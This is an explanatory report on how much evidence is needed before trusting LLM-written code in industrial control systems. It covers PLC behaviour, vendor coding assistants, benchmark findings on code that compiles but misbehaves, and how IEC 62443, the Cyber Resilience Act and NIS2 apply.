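# Security assurance for AI-generated code in industrial control systems and critical infrastructure

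## Control systems and the code that AI now writes for them

An industrial control system runs a physical process. Sensors measure the process, a computer calculates a response, and valves, pumps, motors or breakers carry it out. These systems treat drinking water, generate electricity, refine oil and assemble cars. Together with building automation, rail control and similar systems, they make up operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from the information technology (IT) of offices and data centres.

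Engineers have traditionally written the programs for these systems by hand. Since about 2023, researchers and control equipment manufacturers have also used large language models (LLMs) to write them, and several manufacturers now sell assistants that do this. Security assurance for such code means gathering enough evidence to justify trusting a program with equipment that an attacker may try to misuse. The amount of evidence needed depends on the machine that runs the program and on what that machine controls.

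### The controller and its scan

The basic unit of OT is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor sends a measurement to a controller, which compares it with a set point, the value the operators want, and commands an actuator such as a valve. Operators watch the loop and change its set points through a screen called the human-machine interface (HMI).

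Factory controllers are usually programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read sensors and drive equipment. Refineries and power stations often use a distributed control system (DCS), in which a supervisory level coordinates many controllers, but engineers program those controllers in much the same way as PLCs.

A PLC runs its program repeatedly for as long as it has power, and each pass is called a scan. At the start of a scan, the PLC copies the state of every input into memory. It runs the program using that copy, writes the results to the outputs, communicates with other devices, and starts again. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), a paper on mathematical verification of PLC programs, gives a typical scan time of 1 to 100 milliseconds. For DCS work, *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research centre of the equipment maker ABB, gives 100 to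 1,000 milliseconds as an example. Because the copy doesn't change during a scan, the program cannot react to a new input until the next one, and it may miss a signal shorter than a scan.

The International Electrotechnical Commission defines the programming languages in its standard IEC 61131-3. The current edition (IEC, 2025) has one textual language, Structured Text (ST), and two graphical ones, ladder diagram and function block diagram. It also includes a notation called the sequential function chart, which organises a program into steps. The previous edition (IEC, 2013) had a second textual language, Instruction List, and plants still run old programs written in languages of that type.

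ST looks like the teaching language Pascal. Here is a complete ST statement that runs a motor from two push buttons:

`Motor := (Start OR Motor) AND NOT Stop;`

An engineer drawing the same logic as a ladder diagram would put two contacts in parallel, one for the start button and one for the motor itself, then a contact for the stop button in series with them, then a coil for the motor. The drawing imitates the wiring of electrical relays, and *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026), a paper on verifying ladder programs, cites that familiarity as the reason ladder is the most widely deployed PLC language. In a function block diagram, the engineer uses lines to connect ready-made boxes, such as a timer and a pump controller. LLMs produce text, and the first assistants concentrated on textual notations, so ST is more prominent in research on AI-written control code than in many plants.

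### How control code differs from office software

The motor statement already shows one difference, which is that the program keeps state from one scan to the next. When the operator presses the start button, `Start` becomes true and so does `Motor`. When the operator lets go, `Start` becomes false, but the `Motor` on the right-hand side still holds its value from the previous scan, so the motor keeps running until someone presses stop. When neither button is pressed, you can't tell from the inputs alone whether the motor is running. Larger programs keep much more state, in counters, timers and sequences, and timers also depend on elapsed time. For this reason, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) hold in *Compilation Is Not Correctness* that a test of PLC behaviour has to fix the order of the inputs, the starting values, the passage of time and the scans at which the tester observes the program.

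Whether the statement is correct also depends on the plant's wiring, which the code does not show. Electricians commonly wire a stop button so that current flows while nobody is pressing it, because a broken wire then has the same effect as a pressed button. With that wiring, the `Stop` input is true at rest, and the motor could run only while somebody held the stop button down. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, had a similar problem when they connected an LLM to a small sorting machine for coloured metal discs at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany. They gave the model the list of inputs and outputs, the signal names and existing program fragments, but still had to explain where the magazines stood, which sensor reading meant that a magazine was loaded, and in which direction the belt ran.

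Generated control code can also fail because equipment takes a varying amount of time to act. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that must hold a workpiece before a lift rises. One generated program sends the closing command to the gripper and, after a set delay, the raising command to the lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper closes slowly, even within its permitted range, the lift rises without the workpiece. A sound program would wait for evidence that the gripper is holding the workpiece.

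A controller that responds late may let a tank overflow or a machine run past its stop. According to NIST, IT systems need high throughput but can often tolerate delay, whereas OT systems can accept modest throughput but not high delay or irregular timing. Many controllers also have little spare memory or computing power, and older ones may lack encryption, error logs or password protection and have no room to add them.

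Mistakes in this code last because control systems stay in service for years and are hard to patch. NIST puts the typical life of an IT component at three to five years and that of an OT component at 10 to 15, and some OT systems run for more than 20. Stopping the controller stops the process, so owners have to plan outages days or weeks ahead and cannot install a fix as soon as it appears. The vendor and the user both need to test the change first, the system may need revalidation afterwards, and the vendor may have stopped supporting the underlying operating system. An owner that installs a third-party security product without the vendor's approval can lose service support. Much of the assurance work that an office software team could leave until next week's release therefore has to happen before a controller goes into service.

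### Security and functional safety

The rest of this report considers both the security and the functional safety of control systems. Security is about whether someone can make a system do what its owner did not intend, while functional safety is about whether it can fail and hurt people by accident.

The formal definitions of security and functional safety differ slightly from these everyday versions. *Extract from Standards Landscape, Ongoing Activities & Strategy* (Belliardi, 2026), by the secretary of the IEC committee responsible for industrial control, presents them side by side. The draft of a new edition of IEC 62443, the international series of security standards for industrial automation, defines security as freedom from unauthorised access and from "unauthorized or accidental change, destruction or loss". Under this definition, an assistant that overwrites the wrong block of a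 working program causes a security problem even if no attacker is involved. The safety standard IEC 61508 defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs.

Koziolek and colleagues use the example of a reactor in a fertiliser plant. The written requirement allows acid to flow in only while the reactor is more than 20 and less than 90 percent full. If the programmer stores the upper limit as a variable that operators can change from their screen, and the program doesn't check that the new value is in range, an operator who means to type 80 but types 800 disables the protection against overfilling. An attacker who reaches the same variable over the plant network can disable it on purpose. A safety analysis that considered only broken sensors and stuck valves would miss both problems.

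The draft IEC 62443 text states that a control system "cannot be deemed to be safe if it is not also secure". When safety engineers calculate how likely a protective function is to fail, they assume that the function in the controller is the one they approved, so the result is no longer valid if someone can alter that function.

Plants with serious hazards add a safety instrumented system, a second line of defence whose separate sensors, logic and valves bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Owners historically kept this system physically apart from the ordinary control system. NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate, which is convenient for operators but means that isolation alone is no longer enough to secure them. Security measures can also create hazards, for example by locking an operator out during an emergency, and NIST rules out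 any that impair safety.

### Who writes what

IEC 62443 divides the work among three roles, defined in *The Structure and Contents of the ISA/IEC 62443 Series*, a guide from the chip maker Microchip. The product supplier makes components, such as PLCs. The system integrator configures components, combines them into a control system and installs it. The asset owner operates the system. One company can hold more than one role, as when a water utility's own engineers program its pumps. *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series*, a white paper from ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the standards, treats security as a responsibility these parties share.

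The roles correspond to two kinds of code. Product code is the firmware or software that a supplier ships inside a control product and sells to many plants, such as the operating system of a PLC, the part that interprets network messages, or a library of standard function blocks. Suppliers write much of it in general-purpose languages such as C. Application code is the control logic for one plant. An integrator or the plant's own engineers write it, usually in the IEC 61131-3 languages. Industrial Cyber's *ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance releases guide to ISA/IEC 62443 standards* explains that the standards likewise have two lifecycles, one for developing a product and one for the automation solution built from products.

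A flaw in firmware exists in every plant that bought the device, but thousands of users and a fair number of security researchers may run into it, and the supplier has a team that can publish a fix. A flaw in application code usually exists in only one plant, and people outside that plant are unlikely to look for it. The distinction is less clear when an integrator copies the same pump routine into twenty waterworks, because the routine is then close to a product, even if the contracts do not call it one.

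### What the assistants do

Here, a coding assistant means an LLM, alone or as an agent with tools, that writes or changes code for an engineer. In the simplest use, the engineer describes a function in ordinary language and the model drafts ST, C firmware or a script for the engineer to copy, correct and compile.

A more ambitious use of AI starts from the customer's requirements. Process engineers describe a planned plant in a control narrative, a prose document that runs from five pages to more than 500. Control engineers read it and build the logic by hand, which Koziolek and colleagues estimate takes one to two hours, before testing, for a section like the one on the fertiliser reactor. A mid-sized plant can occupy ten engineers for more than a year. Their system, Spec2Control, splits the narrative into sections and has an LLM choose the control strategy and function blocks for each,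 then write the connections in a compact text notation. Software that uses no AI turns that notation into a function block diagram. A control engineer supervises, and the system asks for a decision when its confidence is low. ABB is building Spec2Control into its commercial engineering tools, and the ABB team estimates that it saves 94 to 96 percent of the labour on the team's own test cases. However, the same paper describes control narratives as sometimes inexact, inconsistent and incomplete, and an experienced engineer who spots a gap can call the customer.

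The largest change since 2025 is that assistants have begun to act inside the engineering software. Automation World's *Siemens Demonstrates Generative AI Copilot to Automate Engineering Tasks* reported that Siemens showed a beta version at a trade fair in late 2025 that generated and modified parts of a project itself, whereas earlier tools had offered suggestions. Siemens began selling the successor, the Eigen Engineering Agent, in April 2026. Siemens (2026) describes it as able to plan a task, write the code, configure the system and repeat until the result meets preset benchmarks, all within TIA Portal, the software in which engineers program Siemens controllers. The product page, Siemens' *Eigen Engineering Agent*, lists code in ladder and in SCL (Siemens's name for ST), test logic, repairs to code that will not compile, scripts for operator screens, drive parameters and network configuration.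 One product can therefore supply both a program and its tests. Siemens advertises work two to five times faster than manual workflows and solution quality up to 80 percent higher, but it does not explain in the announcement how it measured either figure or what it counts as quality, so the figures are better read as marketing claims than as estimates of what a plant should expect.

Rockwell Automation, a large American maker of controllers, describes a comparable tool, *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot*, in more cautious terms. The assistant can create ladder and ST routines, assign a program to a particular controller and schedule it to run. Rockwell warns that it may display inaccurate information, and that engineers who edit the project by hand must send an update command, or the assistant may keep working from an outdated version. The assistant can explain safety-related code but cannot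 modify it, a restriction that the Siemens material does not mention.

Kersting and Benndorf divide these powers into four levels. At the first, the assistant only talks. At the second it shows code on request, at the third the engineer has it compile the code, and at the fourth the engineer confirms that the code should go to a real PLC. In their demonstration, an engineer went from a question about disc colours to a running machine in one conversation, and the only automatic check was that the code compiled. That was reasonable for a test rig that sorts discs, but if a waterworks used the same process for a dosing pump, the engineer's confirmation would be the only approval the code received.

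All of this concerns AI used at design time. The model writes a program, the engineer loads it, and the controller then runs ordinary code with no model present. Trained models can also run in the plant itself, where they predict faults or adjust a process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, is mainly about this second use. It describes LLMs as typically running in a company's business networks, well away from the controllers. That is a fair description of where LLMs operate, but code that an LLM wrote on an office computer can still end up in a controller.

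### How widespread it is

Good figures on the use of AI-generated code in control systems are scarce. The most direct come from RunSafe Security (2025), which surveyed more than 200 people in the United States, Britain and Germany who work on embedded systems, the computers built into devices, in critical infrastructure. It found that 80.5 percent currently used AI tools in development and that 83.5 percent had put AI-generated code into production systems, including industrial controls, medical devices, vehicles and energy infrastructure. RunSafe sells protection for embedded software, so it has a commercial interest in the results. The sample also leans towards people who write product code, so it is weak evidence about integrators who program equipment such as bottling lines. Even allowing for these limits, the survey suggests that AI-generated code is no longer confined to laboratories.

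To assess the code, 28.5 percent of the same respondents refer to IEC 62443 and 44 percent rely on internal standards, according to *AI Is Accelerating Embedded Software Development, and Organizations Must Evolve Security Practices* (Landon, 2025).

There is even less evidence for application code. Siemens reports pilots with more than 100 companies in 19 countries and says that the agent is available to the more than 600,000 users of TIA Portal, but the second figure counts potential users of the agent, not actual ones. Neither figure measures how many AI-written programs now run pumps and presses. Plant owners may not know either, because a finished ST program doesn't show who or what drafted it.

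An engineer at the supplier, the integrator or the plant still has to approve each of these programs. That engineer did not write the code and may have had only an afternoon to read it. What evidence should they require before the code controls equipment?

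## What goes wrong in AI-written control code

The easiest evidence to get about a control program is that it compiles. A compiler checks that code follows the rules of the language, for example that every variable is declared, the types match, and every function the program calls exists. It has no information about the plant, so it can accept a program that runs a pump dry. Several research groups have run AI-written control programs to see how often those that compile also do their job.

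### Code that compiles and is still wrong

Until recently, AI-written control code often failed to compile, because models have little public Structured Text to learn from and each manufacturer has its own dialect and functions. In *AutoPLC*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested several general models on 914 programming tasks for Siemens controllers and for CODESYS, a programming system that runs on many makes of controller. Code from the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compiled in 58 percent of the CODESYS tasks, but in only 15 and 27 percent of the tasks in two Siemens collections. The team's own system, AutoPLC, looks up similar programs and the manufacturer's descriptions of its functions before writing code, then submits the code to the manufacturer's compiler and repairs it up to three times. This raised the compile rate above 90 percent in all three collections, for about 13 cents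 a task.

The team then ran the programs for 71 CODESYS tasks where both AutoPLC and a rival tool had produced code that compiled, using about ten tests per task. AutoPLC's programs passed every test in only 35 of the 71 tasks, and the rival's in 34.

Chen and colleagues measured the same gap on a larger scale in October 2026 with CycleBench, a set of 301 ST tasks. Each task has a description of the required behaviour, a list of inputs and outputs, and a working reference program that the model never sees. The test software runs the generated program and the reference with the same inputs, starting values and clock, and compares every output after every scan. A single mismatch counts as a failure. Eight models attempted all the tasks, once from a plain prompt and once through each of three published generation methods, including an adapted AutoPLC. Of the 9,632 attempts, 83.99 percent compiled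 and 72.07 percent matched the reference, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled did not match it.

The results get worse quickly as programs get longer. From a plain prompt, the models succeeded on 87.17 percent of tasks when the reference program had 20 lines or fewer, and on 48.61 percent when it had more than 80. Compile rates fell much less, from 90.83 to 72.69 percent. About one in 25 of the short programs that compiled misbehaved, compared with one in three of the long ones, so successful compilation is weaker evidence that a program works when the program is long and harder to read.

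Better models have raised the rates at which code compiles and behaves correctly, but the gap between the two rates has stayed at about 12 percentage points. Code from OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, compiled on 84.39 percent of tasks and behaved correctly on 72.76 percent. For GPT-5.5, from 2026, the figures were 96.68 and 84.39 percent.

### Errors that later scans conceal

Some of the wrong programs produce the right outputs most of the time. One of the CycleBench tasks is a shift register, a row of memory bits that all move one place along whenever a signal arrives, while a new bit enters at the start. Factories use shift registers to track items on a conveyor. GPT-4o moved the bits in the order in which most people would describe the job:

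`Q0 := D0; Q1 := Q0; Q2 := Q1; Q3 := Q2;`

A controller executes these statements in order, so `Q0` already holds the new value when the second statement copies it, and that value reaches all four bits in one scan. The reference program starts from the far end and copies each old value before overwriting it. In the test, all four bits were one at scan 11, and a zero entered at scan 12. The register should then have held one zero and three ones, but the generated program had four zeros. If the ones had marked defective bottles, the program would have lost track of three of them. At scan 14 the test reset the register to zero in both programs, and they agreed from then on, so a check of only the final outputs would have missed the error.

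A second program switched on a light when a sensor detected motion and used a timer to keep it on for a while after the motion stopped. The program called the timer before passing it the current sensor reading, so the timer used the reading from the previous scan. The light came on one scan late and then worked correctly. That delay doesn't matter for a light, but in a fast machine the same mistake could let a part travel past the pusher that should have caught it.

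Chen and colleagues worked out how many such errors a less frequent check would miss. They took 157 misbehaving programs that five of the models had written from a plain prompt, and pretended to look at only some of the scans:

| Scans that the tester checks | Share of the 157 failures missed |
|---|---|
| Every second scan | 7.01% |
| Every fifth scan | 21.66% |
| Every tenth scan | 29.94% |
| Only the last scan | 62.42% |

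The first three rows also include the first and last scan of each test run. With a check at every fifth scan, the share missed ranged from 12.10 to 28.03 percent, depending on the scan from which the tester started counting.

A reviewer with access to the code sorted the same failures by cause. Mistakes in updating outputs, like the one in the shift register, accounted for 27.4 percent, arithmetic and boundary errors for 22.3 percent, and errors in timing or in the order in which the program calls its blocks for 15.9 percent. Most of the rest involved resets and priorities, memory that the program should have kept, or detecting when a signal changes.

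### Programs in a simulated plant

CycleBench uses a fixed script of inputs, but in a plant the inputs depend on what the program has just done. If a program never opens a valve, the tank never fills and the level sensor never reads full. PLCWorld, built by Kim and colleagues and also published in October 2026, includes this dependence. After each scan, it updates a simulated machine according to the program's outputs and calculates the next sensor readings.

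PLCWorld has 100 tasks, half on positioning and moving equipment (motion control) and half on picking up, carrying and delivering workpieces (material handling). Kim's team runs each program under several conditions, such as a slower device or a different starting position, which gives 473 combinations of task and condition. Easy tasks involve one basic function, medium tasks involve several interdependent functions of one job, and hard tasks involve separate jobs that share the same equipment. A run succeeds if the machine reaches its goal in time and in a permitted order. The software separately records safety violations, such as a prohibited movement or an operation without its interlock (the condition that must hold before a machine may act).

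GPT-5.5, the best of the six models overall, succeeded in 83.96 percent of easy cases, 84.09 percent of medium cases and 24.51 percent of hard cases. Its results for the two halves of the benchmark were:

| Difficulty | Motion control: success | Motion control: safety violation | Material handling: success | Material handling: safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.33% | 1.67% | 97.83% | 0.00% |
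| Medium | 75.58% | 7.05% | 93.06% | 1.77% |
| Hard | 15.97% | 65.12% | 27.87% | 32.24% |

The violation rates count only programs that were fit to run. On hard tasks, programs from the other five models broke a safety rule in 37.5 to 75 percent of motion cases and in 32 to 62 percent of handling cases. Kim and colleagues warn against attributing the whole drop to shared equipment, because hard tasks also have many more signals. The hard motion tasks average 128 inputs and outputs, compared with about nine for the easy ones.

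A machine can also break a safety rule while completing its task. Code written by Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 71 of its 758 successful cases. A test that only checked whether the workpiece had arrived would have passed all 71.

A control program needs testing under several conditions because some faults appear only in certain ones. In one of the easy handling tasks, the gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close, and the controller scans every 10 milliseconds. A program that waited 0.15 seconds before lifting would work every time with a fast gripper, but with a slow one it would lift up to five scans too early, before the gripper had hold of the workpiece. An engineer who tried this program on a new machine might see no fault until the gripper wore and slowed down.

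The most common symptom was failure to complete the task validly by its deadline, which occurred in 72.92 percent of the 3,331 cases that ran and then failed or broke a rule. Few of these cases were just slow, since fewer than 2 percent succeeded when Kim's team doubled the time allowed. A program that waits forever is usually less dangerous than one that acts too soon, but it can be just as harmful in a process that needs continuous control, such as cooling.

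### Asking the model to check its own work

To deal with model mistakes, Chen and colleagues tried a method called CycleGen, which has a model write several versions of a program and tests them. The model first writes a set of tests from the task description. It then writes five programs in a separate session, without access to those tests. Software returns compiler errors to the model for one round of repair, runs the tests on the programs that compile, and selects the one that passes the most tests.

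CycleGen raised the share of correct programs from 74.63 to 83.31 percent but used about nine times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Most of the gain came from more attempts. Taking the first program that compiled out of five, with no repair or testing, already gave 79.94 percent. Weaker models benefited most: Qwen3-Coder-Next gained 15 points, while GPT-5.5 gained just over two. Going from five programs to eight brought no further gain overall across the models. Even with CycleGen, 11.59 percent of attempts compiled and then failed when run.

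The models often wrote faulty tests. In a pilot study on 24 tasks, Chen's team ran 138 of the model-written test sets against the correct reference program. The program passed 75 of them and failed the other 63, usually because the model had predicted the wrong output.

Kim and colleagues tested four published systems that generate code and then check it, two of them with a model checker, software that tries to prove properties of a program. All four ran on GPT-5.5. With a plain prompt, the model alone succeeded in 61.10 percent of PLCWorld cases, while the four systems succeeded in 57.93, 52.85, 63.00 and 55.39 percent. None of the differences from the plain prompt was large enough to rule out chance. On hard motion tasks, all four did worse than the plain prompt. The original systems might do better, because Kim's team rebuilt parts of them and ran them in an environment they weren't designed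 for. Still, the result fits CycleGen's small gain with GPT-5.5. Much of what these systems do is get code to compile, and a strong model's code already compiles.

The 63.00 percent figure is for AutoPLC, whose results show that code can compile and still fail when it controls a machine. Of its 100 PLCWorld programs, 94 compiled in CODESYS. Kim's team ran those 94 programs in 452 cases. In 179 of the cases, or about 40 percent, the machine failed its task, broke a safety rule or did both.

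### Wrong values when the plant is already in trouble

The logic that matters most for safety runs when a sensor fails or a measurement leaves its normal range. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026), a study from the appliance maker Midea and its robot subsidiary KUKA, gives an example from a refinery. The program must set a control value to 500 if the flow is too low and to 2500 if the flow transmitter fails, with the transmitter fault taking priority. One generated program sets the fault value first and the low-flow value in a later statement, so if both conditions hold, the low-flow value overwrites the fault value. That combination is quite likely, because a failed flow transmitter can read zero. The program compiled, and the team found the error by reading the code. Another generated program sent 2500 for both low flow and a transmitter fault, which the team discovered only by running it.

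Tu's team tested generated logic inside 65 existing projects and compared its outputs with those of a reference. In the strongest setup of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 7.1 percent of all checks produced a wrong value during normal operation, and another 17.3 percent produced one when the test pushed a measurement past its limit. Testing only normal operation would therefore have missed most of the wrong values. The figures don't show how much more likely an error is beyond the limits, because the tests may have included more checks there. In another 18.2 percent of checks, the program ran but the expected output was missing.

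Human reviewers noticed similar gaps in AutoPLC's code. Yang and colleagues asked five people with PLC experience to rate a sample, and the programs that compiled averaged above 4 out of 5 for correctness and safety. But one engineer pointed out that a function accepted a frequency of zero or below, which could cause a runtime error. Another objected to the interlock between a motor's forward and reverse directions. The program used the state of the button to determine whether it was safe to reverse, but a relay takes time to open after the operator lets go. During that time both relays may be closed, which in a typical three-phase motor circuit causes a short circuit.

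The best result in the other direction comes from the ABB study of control narratives, in which Koziolek and colleagues had GPT-5 build function block diagrams for 65 plant sections. The model picked the right control strategy every time and made 98.6 percent of that strategy's connections correctly. One reason is that it only had to choose and connect ready-made blocks, which removes many chances to get timers and stored values wrong. However, the comparison left out the surrounding Boolean logic, which includes many of the interlocks, because engineers can write it correctly in many different ways. The model also invented a value or missed a specified one in five of 173 alarm settings. At that error rate, about 3 percent, a plant with several thousand alarms would have around a hundred wrong ones.

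Tu's team took its 65 tasks from the same plant descriptions, and its best average score for matching the reference outputs was 52.2 out of 100. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable because they used different models and tools, and Tu's score requires exact agreement. But the gap suggests that a diagram can have the right blocks in the right places and still behave wrongly.

### Security flaws in AI-written C and scripts

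None of the experiments above includes an attacker. The evidence on security flaws comes mainly from ordinary software, and how well it applies to control systems varies.

The most relevant test for product code is SecureVibeBench, a set of 105 tasks in C and C++. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports its results. The designers drew the tasks from 41 open-source projects, at points where a programmer had introduced a real vulnerability. They found those points through OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs malformed data to make them fail. Five coding agents, each paired with five language models, wrote the code, and the designers checked it with functional tests and with security analysis both before and during execution. The best pairing produced code that was both correct and secure 23.8 percent of the time. The remaining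 76.2 percent includes code that did not work, so the figure does not establish the survey's conclusion that agents are more often wrong about security than right.

PLC firmware, much of it written in C, closely resembles these tasks because it reads messages that anyone on the network may be able to send. A memory error, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for a message, can let the sender crash the controller or take it over. Application code runs less risk of this, since most ST programs don't manage memory directly. But some dialects allow it. Yang and colleagues note that code for Beckhoff controllers can use pointers, which are variables that hold a memory address and are a common source of such errors in C.

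*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) finds that when agents add to a code base, they carry its existing weaknesses into the new code. This is a concern for firmware that suppliers have maintained for 20 years. The paper also explains why benchmark scores overstate how secure code is. Benchmarks usually run a set of prepared attacks. If one succeeds, the code is vulnerable, but if all fail, another attack might still work. The share of programs that pass is therefore an upper limit on the share that is secure.

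Other studies find flaws in general-purpose code. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven popular models and found vulnerabilities in the code of all seven, most of high or critical severity. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that faulty cryptography settings made up 24.82 percent of the vulnerabilities in Java code by Claude Sonnet 4. It also describes code that reads XML, a common format for exchanging data, with unsafe default settings that can let an attacker's file make the server open other files. These results have little bearing on a pump routine in ST, but they matter for the software around it, such as the server that stores measurements or the web page on which operators change set points.

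Plants also use many small scripts, often in Python, to collect readings or produce reports. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) studies Python code that passes automatic inspection and then fails under attack. An AI agent writes several attacks for each suspected weakness and confirms a vulnerability only when one of them works on the running program.

AI-written scripts that communicate with controllers can also use a library meant for another manufacturer's equipment. Each manufacturer's controllers use particular protocols, so a Python library for Siemens controllers will not normally work with a Schneider one. *Real Package, Wrong Controller* (Rashid, Hira and Rath, 2026) examined 883 AI-written Python scripts. Among those intended for a single make of controller, 14.2 percent tried to communicate through a library with no documented support for that make, most often by using the Siemens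 library with Schneider equipment. Earlier research had concentrated on libraries that models invent, which are dangerous because an attacker can publish harmful code under the invented name. A check for invented names missed 28 of the 29 mismatched scripts in the sample where Rashid's team tested it, because the libraries were real.

The 14.2 percent rate is uncertain because Rashid and colleagues took the intended controller from the file names. When they identified it from the text of the script instead, the rate roughly halved in the scripts where they could compare the two methods. The scripts come from a study of how models might help people attack PLCs, but a script for reading tank levels uses the same libraries, so the mistake could easily occur there too. It would more often produce a script that doesn't work than one that does damage.

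### Six kinds of fault

The failures in these studies fall into six groups, which differ in where they occur and in whether a compiler would notice them.

| Kind of fault | Example | Code most at risk | Does a compiler catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic | The low-flow value replaces the value for a transmitter fault | Application code | No |
| Timing and state | The lift rises after a fixed wait; the shift register loses its stored bits | Application code | No |
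| Missing range and authority checks | A function accepts a frequency of zero; anyone on the plant network can raise a tank's upper limit | Application code and product code | No |
| Memory errors | A program writes past the end of the space reserved for a message | Product code in C and C++ | Seldom |
| Invented functions or libraries | The code calls an instruction that the controller doesn't have | Application code and scripts | Usually, in ST and C; Python fails only when the script runs |
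| Insecure defaults | A server reads XML files with unsafe settings | Servers and operator screens around the controller | No |

There is the least evidence about authority checks, which establish whether the person or device sending a command has the right to send it. CycleBench and PLCWorld test whether a program does what its specification requires, and a specification for a pump rarely mentions who may change the pump's settings. A program can therefore get a perfect score on both and still accept commands from any computer on the network. The benchmarks also measure only accidental errors, not flaws that someone has deliberately trained a model to insert.

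### How far the numbers can be trusted

The test programs are small. The median reference program in CycleBench has 29 lines and the longest has 170, while Koziolek and colleagues describe real control systems with thousands of diagrams. Since success rates fall as programs get longer, the average scores probably overstate how well the models would perform on real systems. The tasks also come with complete descriptions reviewed by practising engineers, and real projects often lack these. Kersting and Benndorf had to describe the layout of their sorting machine to the model, but they have not yet measured how much difference such a description makes.

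In other ways the tests are harsher than real work. Most of the models had one attempt with no engineer to correct them, and CycleBench fails a program for a difference in a single scan, which may not affect the equipment. The answer keys also contain mistakes. PLC engineers who checked an older set of 117 tasks for Tu's team found defects in the expected answers of 43. PLCWorld's simulated machines are simplified too. Kim and colleagues confirmed that their software detects all 542 faulty programs they wrote to test it, but they have not compared the simulated machines with measurements from real equipment.

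The models tested are no longer the newest, and scores are rising quickly. GPT-4o succeeded in only 2.18 percent of PLCWorld cases, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62.65 percent. Most of GPT-4o's programs failed a basic check of their form and never ran. Some of the errors described here may already be rare in current models. The gap between compiling and behaving correctly is likely to last longer, because it was as wide for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-4o.

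Most of these studies do not compare AI with people. Neither CycleBench nor PLCWorld includes a score for engineers who wrote programs from the same descriptions. Rashid and colleagues found no mismatched libraries in human-written code, but they had only 28 files to check. Every task in SecureVibeBench marks a place where human programmers had already made a mistake, so the 23.8 percent cannot show that AI is worse than they were. At KUKA, several internal projects reported that AI assistance cut PLC development time by 45 percent on average, but that figure does not measure errors. It is therefore still unclear whether AI-written control code contains more faults than the code it replaces. If engineers produce code much faster with AI, the person who approves it would have more faults to find each day even if the error rate stayed the same.

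## Deciding which rules apply to a piece of code

Standards and laws set a minimum for how much evidence an engineer should ask for before approving an AI-written program. Which ones apply depends on where the code runs, who wrote it, who will use it, and the worst it can do. These questions are best settled in that order.

For example, a medium-sized utility might run a water works in the European Union that has four new pieces of code, all drafted by an LLM.

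The firmware in the works' PLC includes a small web server. The supplier wrote it in C, and every customer who buys that model receives it. Maintenance staff use it from a browser to read the controller's status and change settings. If the server mishandles a malformed message, someone on the plant network could take over the controller and everything it runs.

The chlorine-dosing logic also runs in the PLC, but an integrator wrote it in ST only for this site. It reads the water flow and the chlorine concentration and sets the speed of a pump that adds sodium hypochlorite, a liquid disinfectant. Too low a dose can let germs survive in the drinking water, and too high a dose can make people ill.

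A high-level trip protects the tank that stores the hypochlorite. The same integrator wrote the trip's code, but it runs in a separate safety controller with its own level sensor and valve. When the tank is nearly full, the trip closes the filling valve. If the trip fails during a delivery, the tank can overflow and injure people nearby.

One of the utility's engineers wrote the reporting script in Python to compile each month's water-quality readings into a report for the health authority. It runs on an office server, and only the utility uses it.

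If the script can only read copies of the measurements from a database, the worst it can do is send the authority wrong figures. If it reads directly from the PLC through a communication library, it can usually write to the controller too, so a mistake in the script or an intruder on the server could change the dosing set point. The worst case depends on what the code can access, regardless of what its author meant it to do. For the same reason, the worst case for the web server includes everything that could go wrong with the dosing.

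The rules place duties on companies, so the company whose engineer used the LLM and released the code counts as its author, just as it would if the engineer had written the code by hand.

Three sets of rules cover the security of this code. IEC 62443 is a voluntary series of standards that becomes binding when a contract or a regulator requires it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets legal requirements for companies that sell digital products, and its NIS2 directive sets them for organisations that run essential services. Code that prevents accidents also falls under functional safety standards such as IEC 61508.

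| Code | IEC 62443 | Cyber Resilience Act | NIS2 | Functional safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server in PLC firmware | Part 4-1, for the supplier | Yes, as part of the PLC | Indirectly, through the utility's duty to manage supplier risk | Not normally |
| Chlorine-dosing logic | Part 2-4 for the integrator, part 2-1 for the utility | Yes, if the integrator sells a complete dosing unit; otherwise unclear | Yes, through the utility | Only if the utility relies on it to prevent accidents |
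| High-level trip | Parts 2-4 and 2-1 | As for the dosing logic | Yes, through the utility | Yes |
| Reporting script | Part 2-1, if it connects to the control system | No, because the utility made it for its own use | Yes, through the utility | No |

### The gap in IEC 62443

Part 4-1 of IEC 62443 describes a secure development lifecycle (SDL), a defined process for specifying, designing, writing, testing, patching and retiring a product. SIST's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), the Slovenian edition of a draft European amendment to part 4-1, states that the requirements apply to the product's developer and maintainer but "not to the integrator or product user".

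Part 4-1 therefore applies to the supplier's web server but not to the dosing logic. An integrator can meet all the series' requirements for integrators without following a secure development lifecycle, even though its program controls what goes into the drinking water.

Part 2-4 sets requirements for service providers, the companies that integrate or maintain control systems. It lists capabilities that an owner can require in a contract, grouped into twelve areas that include staffing, network architecture, remote access, user accounts, patching, and backup and restoration. One area covers safety instrumented systems, mainly their connections to other systems and the control of changes to them. For control programs, the integrator's duties are mainly to protect them from unauthorised change, back them up and hand them over in a known state. An integrator could do all of this properly even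 if the dosing logic contained a serious error.

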